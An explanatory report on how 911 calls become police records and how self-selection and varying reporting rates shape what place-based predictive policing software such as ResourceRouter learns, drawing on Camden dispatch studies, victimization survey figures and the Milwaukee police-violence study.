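# Self-selection in 911 call data and what predictive policing models learn from it

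## What is a 911 call record, and how do crime forecasts use it?

People in the United States call 911, the national emergency number, about 240 million times a year, according to Parsons and Wunschel's *Changing Police Practices Means Changing 911* (2020). When a caller needs the police, a computer system records the time, the place, the type of problem, its urgency and, later, the outcome. Police departments keep these records for years. Since about 2010, researchers and software companies have used them, along with the crime reports that result from them, to forecast where crime will happen next. Some departments send patrols to those places.

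A 911 call record exists because someone noticed something and chose to call, so the records are not a random sample of crimes. A street with few records may have little crime, or its residents may seldom call. Whether a forecast can separate these two cases depends a good deal on how an incident becomes a record.

### From incident to record

Suppose a resident of Camden, New Jersey, comes home in the evening to find the back door forced and a laptop gone. This example is set in Camden because researchers at the Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice research and reform organization, traced the city's 911 system in detail. The institute's literature review, *The 911 Call Processing System* (2019), had found no multicity study that followed calls from intake to outcome. *Understanding Police Enforcement* (Neusteter, O'Toole and colleagues, 2020) then mapped the process through site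 visits and interviews in Camden and Tucson, Arizona, and added dispatch data from Detroit, New Orleans and Seattle.

The police don't see the first two steps, in which the resident notices the burglary and decides whether to call. A resident who suspects a relative, or expects nothing useful from the police, may not call, and then no police database will have a record of the burglary.

If the resident does call, a call-taker answers. Call-takers are often not police employees. In Camden, they have worked for a county communications center since December 2017. The call-taker works out whether the problem belongs to the police, the fire department or an ambulance crew, and types the details into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. This creates a dispatch record, which includes a call type such as "burglary", a short free-text narrative and a priority code that determines how fast the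 police respond. Camden's Priority 1 covers life-threatening incidents in progress. Priority 2 covers incidents in progress or just over, with no known serious injury. A burglary discovered hours later gets Priority 3 if an officer has to come and secure evidence, and Priority 4 if not.

Next a dispatcher, usually a different person from the call-taker, picks an officer based on the call's priority, its location and who is free. In Camden in 2016, the median time from the call-taker's answer to dispatch was six minutes for Priority 3 calls and under a minute for Priority 1 calls. For Priority 3 calls, the officer then took a median of four minutes to arrive. Both the dispatcher and the officer can change the call type or priority, which is one reason the label on a record may not match what happened.

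According to Neusteter and colleagues, the officer at the house can keep the peace, give advice, call in another service, take a report, or enforce the law with a citation or an arrest. The officer then closes the dispatch record with a code for the outcome. A crime report follows only if the officer decides that a crime took place and writes one. That report goes into a second database, the records management system, which most commercial forecasting software draws on.

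Many calls never get that far. Some callers hang up, and call-takers refer others to animal control or to 311, the number for city services. Some departments have a policy of not sending anyone to unverified burglar alarms or minor collisions, and supervisors can end or defer a call manually. Other incidents resolve themselves before an officer arrives.

### Four kinds of police data

Police departments hold four kinds of data that bear on crime forecasting, and different people's choices shape each of them.

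The records described so far are *calls from the public*. Each one reflects the caller's decision to call, then the call-taker's and dispatcher's judgments about its type and priority.

*Officer-initiated records* are stored in the same CAD system as calls from the public and can look much like them in a data file. An officer on patrol stops a car, checks a building or questions a pedestrian without a resident's request, then logs the event. These records reflect where commanders send officers and what the officers choose to act on once there. Police refer to both kinds of record as "calls for service", which can mislead because the mixture varies widely between cities. Calls from the public made up most dispatch entries in Tucson and New Orleans, while officers created most of the entries in Camden and Seattle. Detroit switched from the first pattern to the second between 2017 and 2018.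 In Camden in 2016, only about a quarter of some 280,000 entries came from 911 calls. Neusteter and colleagues caution that the contrast between Camden and Tucson may partly reflect how the departments keep records. Even so, a model trained on Camden's whole dispatch file would mostly reflect where its officers went. Filtering out officer-initiated records helps but misses some. For example, Camden's 911 data for 2016 included 732 pedestrian and traffic stops misfiled as calls from the public.

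*Crime reports* depend on an officer's decision and, in most cases, a caller's. Some begin when an officer comes across a crime on patrol. This is rare for burglary or car theft, which the victim usually discovers, but it is how most drug possession reports begin, because neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to phone the police.

*Arrests* are the furthest removed from the caller. An arrest requires a suspect police can reach and an officer who chooses to make an arrest rather than give a warning or write a report. Most thefts don't lead to an arrest. In Camden and Tucson, nonviolent incidents were more likely to end in an arrest when an officer had started the encounter than when a 911 call had.

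### What people call about

Most 911 calls do not concern crime. The exact share depends on what the analyst counts and how they define the categories, so each figure needs a stated unit.

Few 911 calls report the kind of emergency most people associate with the number, a violent crime in progress. Parsons and Wunschel put such reports at about 1 percent of calls in major cities. The share was similar in Camden, where 1.4 percent of roughly 67,000 calls in 2017 carried a violent-crime type. Another 6.6 percent were classed as domestic violence and 3.3 percent as property crime. All crime types together made up 27 percent of calls, including 7.6 percent that were burglar alarms. Complaints about disturbances, animals, open hydrants and the like made up 25 percent.

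The clearest comparison between calls and officer time comes from Detroit, which publishes its dispatch data. In *Describing the scale and composition of calls for police service*, Langton, Ruiter and Verlaan (2022) sorted about 260,000 calls from the public in 2019 into six categories, leaving out officer-initiated records and administrative entries. They took the categories from Jerry Ratcliffe's 2021 study of Philadelphia, which also used 2019 data.

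| Subject of the call | Detroit, share of calls | Detroit, share of time on scene | Philadelphia, share of calls | Philadelphia, share of officer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 44% | 51% | 40% | 55% |
| Quality of life (disturbances, noise) | 21% | 15% | 24% | 14% |
| Traffic | 12% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Health, including mental health | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Community (missing persons, animals) | 6% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
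| Proactive (mostly investigations) | 6% | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| Unclassified | 3% | 2% | – | – |

The two time columns use slightly different measures. For Detroit, Langton and colleagues counted from the first officer's arrival to the last unit's departure, however many officers came. Ratcliffe counted from dispatch to closure and multiplied by the number of officers, which gives more weight to incidents that draw many officers. In both cities, crime takes a larger share of time than of calls. Time per call also varies widely. In Detroit, 15 percent of calls took up half of all the time officers spent on scene.

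Crime makes up 44 percent of calls in Detroit and 27 percent in Camden, partly because the calls were counted differently. "Service assignments" and status entries make up 27 percent of Camden's total, while the Detroit study removed administrative entries before counting. Without those entries, crime's share in Camden rises to about 37 percent. The Detroit study also dropped calls with no recorded time on scene, so its percentages describe only calls that an officer attended. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference between the cities or a difference in how they label calls, and there isn't enough information in the published figures to tell which.

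Raw call volume is a poor measure of crime. A block can generate many calls because of a noisy bar, a faulty alarm or a resident in a long mental health crisis. Parsons and Wunschel call the link between a neighborhood's call volume and its crime rate "tenuous at best". Forecasters therefore usually discard most calls and keep a few crime categories, which makes it more important who reports those crimes.

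### Self-selection and the reporting rate

Statisticians call it *self-selection* when people enter a dataset through their own choices. An online poll, for example, counts only the people who choose to answer. Similarly, the crimes in 911 data are those that someone thought worth reporting, and they may differ from the crimes nobody called about.

The *reporting rate* puts a number on this. It is the share of crimes of a given kind, in a given place, that someone reports to the police. To a first approximation,

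recorded crimes = crimes that happened × reporting rate.

A neighborhood with 60 recorded burglaries may have had 100 burglaries and a reporting rate of 60 percent, or 75 burglaries and a rate of 80 percent. Finding out which is true requires information from outside the police files. The main source is victimization surveys, which ask people about crimes they suffered, whether or not they reported them. Victims or others reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, according to the federal survey's estimate.

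The formula is only an approximation because one shooting can bring ten calls, and some calls don't correspond to any incident. It also treats reporting as one decision, although the Camden system involves several. For example, a victim may report a burglary that no officer writes up.

Underreporting matters for deciding where to patrol mainly when the reporting rate differs between places, or changes over time in one place and not in another. If the rate were the same everywhere, it would shrink every neighborhood's count by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged.

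### From past records to a patrol map

*Place-based predictive policing* means forecasting where and when crime will occur in order to decide where officers patrol. Person-based prediction tries to identify likely offenders or victims and relies on different data. William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, popularized the term "predictive policing" in the late 2000s, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026. In 2009, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models. Place-based prediction extends hot spots policing, an older method in which analysts map clusters of past crime and departments concentrate patrols there.

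*A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021), published by the vendor SoundThinking, describes a product that suggests where to patrol across a city and updates those suggestions every shift. It starts with the crime reports in a police department's records management system, each with a type, time and location. The company adds non-police data on weather, school calendars, and the locations of bars, parks and transit stops. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* adds that each type of crime has its own model.

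The software is trained on past examples, each of which pairs the conditions in a small area during a given period (how many burglaries the area had recently, the day of the week, whether it rained) with the result (whether the department recorded a burglary). It adjusts its weights until areas that went on to have recorded burglaries tend to score higher than areas that did not. It then applies those weights to today's conditions to score every area for the coming shift. The highest-scoring areas appear on the officer's screen as colored patches. The officer goes to one, reads a short briefing on the most likely crimes and the recent ones, chooses from a list of non-enforcement activities, and starts a timer that gives an alert after 15 minutes. The time limit is based on research suggesting that visits of 10 to 15 minutes deter the most crime per minute.

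Before deployment, the company tests the model by forecasting the previous six months and comparing the forecasts with, in the guide's words, "crime that actually happened". That phrase is too strong, because the local crime data come from the department's own files. A burglary that nobody reported counts as no burglary in both training and testing. A model could therefore pass the test easily and still miss crime in places where people do not call.

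Forecasts use calls in two ways. In the first, they predict the calls themselves. Among the earlier research that Neusteter and colleagues review, one team used two years of San Francisco emergency calls to predict surges in call volume. Call volume is the right target for staffing a call center, because the center's workload consists of calls and an unreported crime adds nothing to it. A study of Baltimore dispatch data went further and proposed routing patrols through areas with high predicted call volume. When the purpose is to prevent crime, call volume is a proxy for crime, and it also depends on how often people report it. Software that predicts crime reports has nearly the same problem, since most reports of burglary, robbery or theft begin with a call.

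In the second way, calls serve as an early signal of some other event. In a 2015 study of 200,000 calls for service from Boston, Daniel O'Brien and Robert Sampson found that private conflict predicted crime better than public disorder did. A forecaster could therefore treat calls about disputes as a warning of later violence. But if a building's residents never call about fights, the forecaster gets no warning, however many fights occur there. If the outcome also comes from police records, the same failure to report can affect both the input and the outcome.

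### Forecasting products in 2025 and 2026

PredPol, the best-known product in the field, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. It adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raised the expected rate of further crimes nearby. The company counted about 60 US police departments as users in 2019. Los Angeles dropped the software in April 2020, and the city of Santa Cruz, where the company had its headquarters, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and the product no longer exists under either name.

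It shut down two years later. That same year, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018 with the crimes reported there. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the predicted shift, a success rate below half a percent. The software issued about 80 predictions a day in a city whose busiest day saw 22 reported crimes of any type, so most predictions would have been wrong however well it ranked the blocks. The Markup acknowledged that its comparison relied on reported crime. Plainfield officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols.

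Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter and best known for its gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineering team, moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol platform and began acquiring some of its intellectual property. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had bought none of Geolitica's crime-prediction technology or source code. It had already bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018.

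ResourceRouter is now the easiest such product to find in use. SoundThinking (2025) announced in April that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled during 2024, and quoted senior officers from two Indiana departments, South Bend and East Chicago. The South Bend division chief said the system lets the department "direct officers to the right places at the right times". The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, lists two more users in undated entries: Worcester, Massachusetts, and Rocky Mount, North Carolina. SoundThinking's statement of its 2025 results still includes ResourceRouter among the company's products.

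The doubling of customers does not show that forecast-driven patrols also doubled. The announcement gives no number of customers, and it attributes the increase to features that have little to do with forecasting, such as putting gate codes, warrants and lookout notices on officers' phones. A department may also buy a patrol platform without predictions, as San Ramon, California, had already done when it chose the cheapest of Geolitica's three tiers.

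In its guide, SoundThinking lists "predictive policing" among the flawed traditional methods it says ResourceRouter improves on, but the Atlas of Surveillance classifies ResourceRouter as predictive policing. ResourceRouter fits the definition because it forecasts crime risk by place and sends patrols accordingly.

The company says that it models gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, motor vehicle theft and general theft, and that it uses no arrests, social media or personal information. It leaves out drug offenses, vandalism and traffic stops because, it says, the crimes it keeps are "typically called in from the community" and depend less on where police are. The company also says in its guide that the product does not use demographic data, but the guide lists the Census Bureau's American Community Survey as a source for "demographic characteristics such as population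 density and vehicle density". Presumably the company means that it excludes race and similar traits, though the guide does not state this.

Gunfire is the only item on the list that can enter the model without a 911 call. In cities that also buy the company's sensors, the shots they detect are fed directly into the model. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2024 cites an estimate that residents fail to report about 80 percent of these shots to 911.

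## Who calls the police, about which crimes, and who does not?

Police in the United States hear about most stolen cars but only about a quarter of other household thefts. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates the share of each crime that someone reported to the police in 2024: 75 percent of motor vehicle thefts, 73 percent of robberies, 69 percent of aggravated assaults (those involving a weapon or a serious injury), 41 percent of burglaries and trespasses, 40 percent of simple assaults, 25 percent of other thefts, and 24 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. The estimates come from the annual National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency.

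Overall, the police heard about 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes. The property figure is low mainly because other thefts made up 81 percent of property crimes. Vehicle thefts were 6 percent of property crimes but 16 percent of those the police heard about, so the mix of crimes known to the police differs from the mix committed even before any department builds a database.

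### How the survey measures reporting

The survey uses household interviews rather than police records. In a typical year, interviewers speak to about 240,000 people aged 12 or older at randomly sampled addresses. They ask about crimes in the previous six months and, for each one, whether the police found out and why or why not. The Bureau then weights the answers to match the national population and estimates the reporting rate for each type of crime.

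A crime counts as reported if the victim, a witness, a relative, a school official or a workplace manager told the police, or if officers were already at the scene. The report may come days later and need not go through 911. The share of robbery victims who dialed 911 is therefore probably lower than the 73 percent reporting rate for robbery.

Because the survey asks people about themselves and their households, it leaves out homicide, crimes against children under 12, and crimes against businesses, such as shoplifting. If a forecasting model is trained on all burglary reports, its training data will include burglaries of shops and warehouses, for which the survey provides no reporting rate.

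The estimates for less common crimes are also very noisy. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the share of robberies reported to police was 64 percent in 2022, 42 percent in 2023 and 73 percent in 2024. Tapp and Coen class the 2024 rise as statistically significant, but it is hard to think of a change in victims' behavior that would explain both the fall and the rise. A small sample is a simpler explanation. In 2024 the Bureau gave half its sample a new questionnaire, and the old one, which produced these shares, went to only 109,341 people. At about 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people that year, the robbery figure can be based on no more than a few hundred cases. Reporting of serious violence as a whole rose from about half to 60 percent, and the crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, called the smaller sample the most likely cause.

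Published margins of error cover only this kind of noise. In *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (2025), the statistician Sharon Lohr points to a second problem, which is that only about 49 percent of the people selected for the survey in 2024 took part. If people who avoid government interviewers also tend to avoid the police, the survey will overstate how often victims report crimes. The survey's weights can correct for differences in characteristics such as age, but not in willingness to talk to officials.

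Results from the new questionnaire, which fully replaced the old one in January 2025, suggest that the older reporting rates may be too high for some crimes. The two versions ran side by side in 2024, so their estimates for that year should match apart from sampling noise. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) shows that the new version's 2024 estimates were about 30 percent higher for simple assault, 31 percent higher for other theft and 62 percent higher for rape and sexual assault. The estimates for robbery and aggravated assault were nearly the same. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*, observes that the gap was generally wider for crimes that often go unreported. If most of the additional crimes went unreported, the true reporting rates for simple assault, theft and rape are lower than the figures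 above. Vehicle theft doesn't fit this pattern, because it is among the best-reported crimes and the new version's estimate was still about 40 percent higher.

The Bureau has not yet published the share of crimes reported to police in 2025. Its preliminary estimates, released in October 2026, give only the number and rate of crimes, and the final report is due in 2027. The final results will be limited because 53 percent of eligible households took part and interviewing stopped in October and November 2025, when federal funding lapsed. The Bureau also warns against comparing results from the new questionnaire with those from the old one, so a lower share in 2025 would not show that people had become less willing to report.

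The survey's most serious limit for predictive policing is geographic. The usual sample covers about one in 1,200 people aged 12 or older. A neighborhood with 4,000 such residents would on average have three or four people in the survey, and at the national rate they would mention one violent crime about every 13 years. *The Future of the NCVS*, by staff of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, describes an effort to produce estimates below the national level, but that effort enlarged the sample only in the 22 most populous states. The Bureau has also funded statistical models that combine the survey with police data to estimate state crime rates, according to its *Explore statistics on violent and property crime* (2025). Neither approach can give the reporting rate for a single neighborhood, which a forecaster would need.

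### Cities, suburbs and rural areas

The Bureau does compare broad types of place. *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025) combines four years of interviews to reduce noise. The table shows its results beside the annual national shares from Tapp and Coen. Each number is the percentage of crimes that the police heard about.

| Type of crime | US, 2023 | US, 2024 | Urban residents, 2020–2023 | Suburban residents, 2020–2023 | Rural residents, 2020–2023 |
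|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 42 | 73 | 63 | 49 | 73 |
| Aggravated assault | 57 | 69 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Simple assault | 41 | 40 | 32 | 39 | 46 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46 | 24 | 13 | 29 | 52 |
| All violent crime | 45 | 48 | 38 | 43 | 51 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72 | 75 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| Burglary and trespassing | 43 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
| Other theft | 25 | 25 | 20 | 28 | 31 |
| All property crime | 30 | 30 | 25 | 33 | 36 |

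Overall, the police heard about a smaller share of crimes against urban residents than against rural ones. The difference is largest for rape and sexual assault, where they heard about 13 percent of crimes against urban residents and 52 percent of those against rural residents. Both figures are imprecise even with four years of data, but their 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly 6 to 21 percent and 38 to 67 percent, are far apart. Robbery doesn't follow the general pattern, because the police heard about a smaller share of robberies of suburban residents than of urban ones.

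Reporting rates for burglary and vehicle theft show no statistically significant difference between the three types of place. This is mildly reassuring for forecasters, who often model these two crimes. If people report about 42 percent of burglaries in cities and 43 percent in suburbs, a regional map of recorded burglaries will rank the two about correctly. The result is much less useful for judging a map of one city, because the urban figure averages over every city neighborhood in the country, and neighborhoods with high and low reporting could cancel out. Wang and Thompson also classify crimes by where the victim lives, so a suburban resident robbed downtown counts as suburban, while a patrol map would show the robbery downtown.

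### Why people report a crime or stay silent

Much of the variation in reporting comes from how serious the crime is. In 2024, the police learned of 60 percent of violent crimes that caused an injury, 70 percent of those involving a weapon and 75 percent of those involving a firearm, compared with 40 percent of simple assaults. The firearm figure was also 75 percent in 2023, making it one of the steadier estimates. A victim facing a gun urgently needs help, and witnesses also have more reason to call.

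Rape and sexual assault are a clear exception to the tendency for more serious crimes to be reported more often, since they had the lowest reporting share in 2024. The reasons Tapp and Coen list for not reporting crimes in general suggest why. Some victims fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender into trouble. Others consider the matter personal or too trivial, or believe the police could not or would not help. Most of these reasons concern what would happen after the call, so they can apply even when the crime is serious.

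People often report vehicle theft even though nobody gets hurt. The usual explanation is that owners generally need a police report to make an insurance claim. The police also have some chance of finding the car. Someone whose package is stolen from a porch may have no claim worth making and little hope of getting the package back. The insurance explanation is plausible, but we can't test it with national reporting rates because they don't separate insured victims from uninsured ones. If it is right, reporting of theft depends partly on how many residents have insurance and how high their deductibles are, neither of which reflects how much theft there is.

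According to the survey, the police heard about 65 percent of domestic violence in 2024 and 48 percent in 2023, compared with 51 and 45 percent of violence by strangers. These figures don't show that a tie to the offender reduces reporting, even though a victim may live with the offender or depend on them for money or housing. But the survey may overstate the share of domestic violence that is reported. A victim who has told nobody about a violent partner may not tell an interviewer either, particularly if the partner is at home during the interview, and the survey then misses the crime altogether. The same problem could affect rape and sexual assault. The survey counted many more of those crimes under the new questionnaire, which suggests that the old one missed many.

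### Age, sex, race and income

Reporting rates differ most clearly by age. In 2024 the police learned of 22 percent of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 and 58 percent of those against people aged 65 or older, almost the same as in 2023 (23 and 58 percent). Seriousness does not explain the 2024 gap, since about a third of the violence against teenagers was more serious than simple assault, and the share for older people was slightly smaller. Teenagers may tell a school or a parent about a fight, or tell nobody. A neighborhood where many victims are teenagers could therefore have a low reporting rate even if its residents trusted the police as much as people elsewhere did.

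The share differs little by sex. It was 50 percent for male victims and 46 percent for female victims in 2024, and 46 and 44 percent in 2023.

The police learned of a larger share of violent crimes against Black victims than against White victims in both 2023 (56 versus 42 percent) and 2024 (51 versus 48 percent), even though Black Americans on average trust the police less than White Americans do. The share for Hispanic victims was 48 percent in both years. Asian and Pacific Islander victims, whom the survey groups together, had the lowest share, at 29 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2024, although the group is small and its estimates are uncertain.

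Part of the difference in reporting between Black and White victims may come from the kinds of crime they suffered. In both years, a larger share of the violence against Black victims was more serious than simple assault, and people report serious violence more often. Excluding hate crimes, Black victims are also more likely than White victims to report severe incidents, while the two groups report less severe incidents about equally.

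Reporting also varies with the offender's race. In *Racial context and crime reporting*, Xie and Lauritsen (2012) used victim surveys from 40 metropolitan areas to test the sociologist Donald Black's argument that people's use of the law depends on the social standing of both parties. They found that the races of the victim and the offender were more strongly linked to reporting in metropolitan areas with a larger gap in social position between racial groups. An analyst therefore can't apply a national reporting rate for Black or White victims to a particular city.

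The share shows no clear pattern by household income. In 2024 it was 56 percent for victims in households earning less than $25,000, 43 percent in the next bracket and 49 percent in households earning $200,000 or more. In 2023 it was 39 percent for the poorest group and 54 percent for the next bracket. The data are probably too noisy to show a relationship, though it is possible that one reversed within a year.

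### Neighborhood disadvantage

A forecasting model predicts crime by place, so it matters most whether residents of poor neighborhoods are less likely to report crime than residents of richer ones. Several theories predict that they are, because they have less access to the police and trust them less. Schaible and Hughes (2012), in *Neighborhood disadvantage and reliance on the police*, noted that earlier studies had found few such differences. They suspected this was because victimization surveys cover a limited range of victims and offenses.

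Researchers used calls for service from 164 census block groups, which are small areas within a city, in the Pacific Northwest to test whether more disadvantaged block groups made fewer calls than their level of crime would predict. They also looked at calls after the city eliminated a major way of reporting non-emergencies, which could have affected some neighborhoods more than others.

Calls cover a much wider range of problems than the survey does, but they are harder to interpret. Testing whether neighborhoods differ in how often they report crime requires a measure of crime that does not depend on residents calling. Suppose two neighborhoods have 100 burglaries each, and residents report 80 in the first and 40 in the second. An analyst who measured crime from police records would find half as many burglaries and half as many burglary calls in the second neighborhood. The number of calls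 per recorded burglary would be the same in both, so the analyst would miss the difference in reporting.

Counting all calls creates a second difficulty because most don't concern crime. People in a poor neighborhood may call the police about a noisy neighbor or a mental health crisis because they have no one else to call, while people in a richer one call a building manager or a private doctor. The poor neighborhood could make more calls per crime and still report a smaller share of its burglaries.

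Distrust doesn't necessarily keep people from calling the police. In Chicago, neighborhoods that were more segregated in 1990, and whose residents were more cynical about police protection, had more 911 calls in 2006 to 2008, independently of police reports of crime. People can doubt that the police will treat them well and still call when they have no other way to stop a fight.

So disadvantage has no consistent effect on reporting that a forecaster could correct for. Raising the crime counts of every poor or mostly Black neighborhood, on the assumption that its residents under-report, could make the data worse. Neighborhoods in the same city may well report at different rates, but income and race don't reliably predict which ones report less.

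### Calls about people who have done nothing criminal

So far the errors have been missing records. There is also the opposite error, in which someone calls about a person who has committed no crime. A resident might report a "suspicious" man who is waiting for a friend, and the dispatch system will create a record just as it would for a burglary. The approximation from the previous section then needs another term:

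recorded incidents = crimes that happened × reporting rate + calls about things that were not crimes.

The victimization survey asks people about crimes they suffered, not about calls that others made about them, so it can't measure how often people call 911 when no crime has occurred. The frequency of these calls may also vary between places for reasons unrelated to crime. In some gentrifying neighborhoods, newer residents have organized call trees to flood 911 with complaints about particular properties. An officer who finds no crime usually won't write a crime report, so software that uses crime reports will miss most of these calls, though a dataset of 911 calls will include them.

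Han, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, tried to detect this error indirectly by linking 911 calls in three cities to the police stops that followed.

| City | Years | Calls | Police stops | Share of stops that began with a call | Share of calls that led to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2018–2020 | 19.5 million | 34,009 | 62% | 0.11% |
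| New Orleans | 2014–2020 | 2.2 million | 349,942 | 39% | 6.2% |
| Seattle | 2015–2019 | 0.7 million | 29,743 | 55% | 2.3% |

Few calls led to a stop, but in New York and Seattle most stops began with a call. Callers therefore have a large influence on whom the police stop. The New York data cover only pedestrian stops, which may partly explain why calls there so rarely led to stops.

For each police precinct or district, Han and colleagues estimated how often a reported person went on to face a police action. In New York the action was a use of force at or above a chosen level, such as handcuffing, and in Seattle it was a frisk or an arrest. They then calculated

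Δ = rate for reported White people − rate for reported Black or Hispanic people.

A negative Δ means that reported Black or Hispanic people faced the action more often. Most of the statistically significant differences were negative in New York and Seattle but positive in New Orleans, where reported White people appeared to fare worse.

A gap can arise without any difference in how the police behave, because each group's rate is an average over innocent and guilty people:

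rate = (share innocent × action rate for innocent people) + (share guilty × action rate for guilty people).

Suppose that, regardless of race, police handcuff 10 percent of reported people who committed a crime and 2 percent of those who did not. If half of the reported White people are innocent, police handcuff 6 percent of them. If callers report Black people on weaker grounds, so that three quarters of those reported are innocent, police handcuff 4 percent of them. Δ is then positive and seems to show bias against White people, although the police treated both groups alike and the bias came from the callers.

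Since nobody records who was innocent, the data give only the overall rates. Han and colleagues therefore considered three possible sources of a gap, one at a time: police treatment of innocent people, police treatment of guilty people, and the share of innocent people among those reported. In New York and Seattle, they judged police treatment to be the likely source. In New Orleans, that explanation would mean that police were biased against White people, which they called "not a likely scenario". They concluded instead that the public over-reports incidents involving minorities. *The Police or the Public?*, a short summary of the three-city work, describes the New Orleans pattern more cautiously, as "potentially due to reporting bias".

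The more cautious wording is justified because the conclusion rests on several assumptions. One is that race and criminality are unrelated within a precinct, which Han and colleagues defend as the view that circumstances, not race, lead people to commit crimes. But a precinct is a rough measure of circumstances. New Orleans has only eight police districts, compared with New York's 77 precincts, so one district can include both rich and poor streets. If poverty is correlated with both race and crime within a district, the assumption fails there even though race itself does not cause crime.

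To attribute the whole gap to callers, Han and colleagues also have to assume that New Orleans police treated reported people of every race alike. Δ would still be positive if the police were biased against Black people and callers were even more biased against them. Similarly, a larger bias in police treatment could hide over-reporting in New York.

Even if the share of innocent people is higher among reported Black people, the proposed explanation, over-reporting, is only one possible cause. Under-reporting could also raise that share. If many victims of Black offenders in New Orleans didn't call the police, the data would include fewer guilty Black people, and innocent people would make up a larger share of those reported.

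The most serious difficulty is that the race of most reported people is unknown. Police record race when they stop someone, but not when a call leads to no stop, and New York had about 900 calls for every stop that began with a call. Han and colleagues estimated the missing data by assuming that, for a given type of incident in a given precinct, the people in calls without a stop had the same racial mix as the people in calls with one. They acknowledge that this is imperfect. Their assumption also largely excludes racial bias in the decision to stop someone, and that bias alone could produce the New Orleans pattern.

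Suppose residents make 100 calls of one type, half about White people and half about Black people. Police stop 10 of the White people and handcuff 6, and they stop 20 of the Black people and handcuff 8. The true handcuffing rates are 12 percent of calls about White people and 16 percent of calls about Black people. But because two thirds of the people stopped are Black, the method assumes that two thirds of the calls were about Black people, and it calculates rates of 18 percent for White people and 12 percent for Black people. Δ is positive, as in New Orleans, even though callers in this example reported both groups equally and the police stopped Black people twice as often.

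The New Orleans result therefore shows that over-reporting could explain the data, but not that it happened or how common it was. Better information on race would help distinguish between the explanations. Han and colleagues propose collecting recordings and transcripts of 911 calls, in which callers may describe the person they are reporting.

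## What makes people call more or less when crime stays the same?

A low reporting rate does little harm to a forecast of a neighborhood's crime trend if the rate stays constant. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 burglaries a month and residents report 60. If burglaries rise to 120, recorded burglaries rise to 72, and a model trained on the records gets the 20 percent increase right even though many burglaries are missing. Now suppose burglaries stay at 100 while the reporting rate falls from 60 to 45 percent. Recorded burglaries fall by a quarter, and the model will forecast less crime even though only people's willingness to call has changed.

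For small changes,

percentage change in recorded crime ≈ percentage change in crime + percentage change in the reporting rate.

Police records don't separate changes in crime from changes in reporting. A single survey could in principle correct for a constant reporting rate, but a changing rate must be measured again each time it changes, and the national victimization survey can't provide those measurements for a neighborhood. If crime and reporting move in opposite directions, the records may show no change, and nobody will know they need correcting. Researchers therefore need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on calls, as they do when comparing neighborhoods.

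### Police violence and the Milwaukee dispute

On February 6, 2005, the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* reported that white police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, outside a party in October 2004, and printed a photograph of his swollen face on the front page. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) asked whether the story made residents less likely to report crime. They counted the city's weekly 911 calls from March 2004 to December 2005 in each of 596 census block groups of about 1,000 residents, excluding calls about traffic, fires, medical emergencies and security alarms.

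Their design, an interrupted time series, extends the trend from before the story into the following months and compares it with what happened. In simplified form, the model was

log(expected calls) = usual level for the block group and month + earlier trend + jump + b₁ × weeks since the story + b₂ × weeks² + controls.

There was no jump, meaning no sudden change in calls when the story broke. But b₁ was negative and b₂ slightly positive, so calls declined gradually and later recovered. Desmond and colleagues added up the gap between this curve and the extended trend, and estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over the following year than expected. Residents made about 110,000 such calls that year, so the estimated loss is 17 percent of the expected total. Black neighborhoods accounted for 56 percent of the loss.

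To separate changes in calling from changes in crime, Desmond and colleagues controlled for the number of crimes police recorded in each block group each week. This control is imperfect because recorded crime also falls when residents stop calling. They recognize that some crime probably went unreported and argue that this makes their estimate conservative.

They also ran the analysis on calls about car accidents, which people make for medical or insurance reasons whatever they think of the police. Those calls rose after the story, so a general problem with the 911 system is an unlikely explanation. Homicides, which the police usually learn about whether or not residents trust them, rose as well. There were 87 from March to August 2005, 32 percent more than in the same months of other years.

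The type of call matters more for forecasting than the total number. The 22,200 missing calls include complaints about disturbances and nuisances, most of which forecasters discard. Calls about violent crime fell for a while in White neighborhoods but not in Black ones. A forecast of violence in Black neighborhoods could still have been wrong if violence rose, as the homicide count suggests, and calls did not rise as much.

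The same method gave mixed results for three other cases. Calls in Milwaukee fell after news of another local beating, that of Danyall Simpson, and after New York police killed Sean Bell. They rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland, California.

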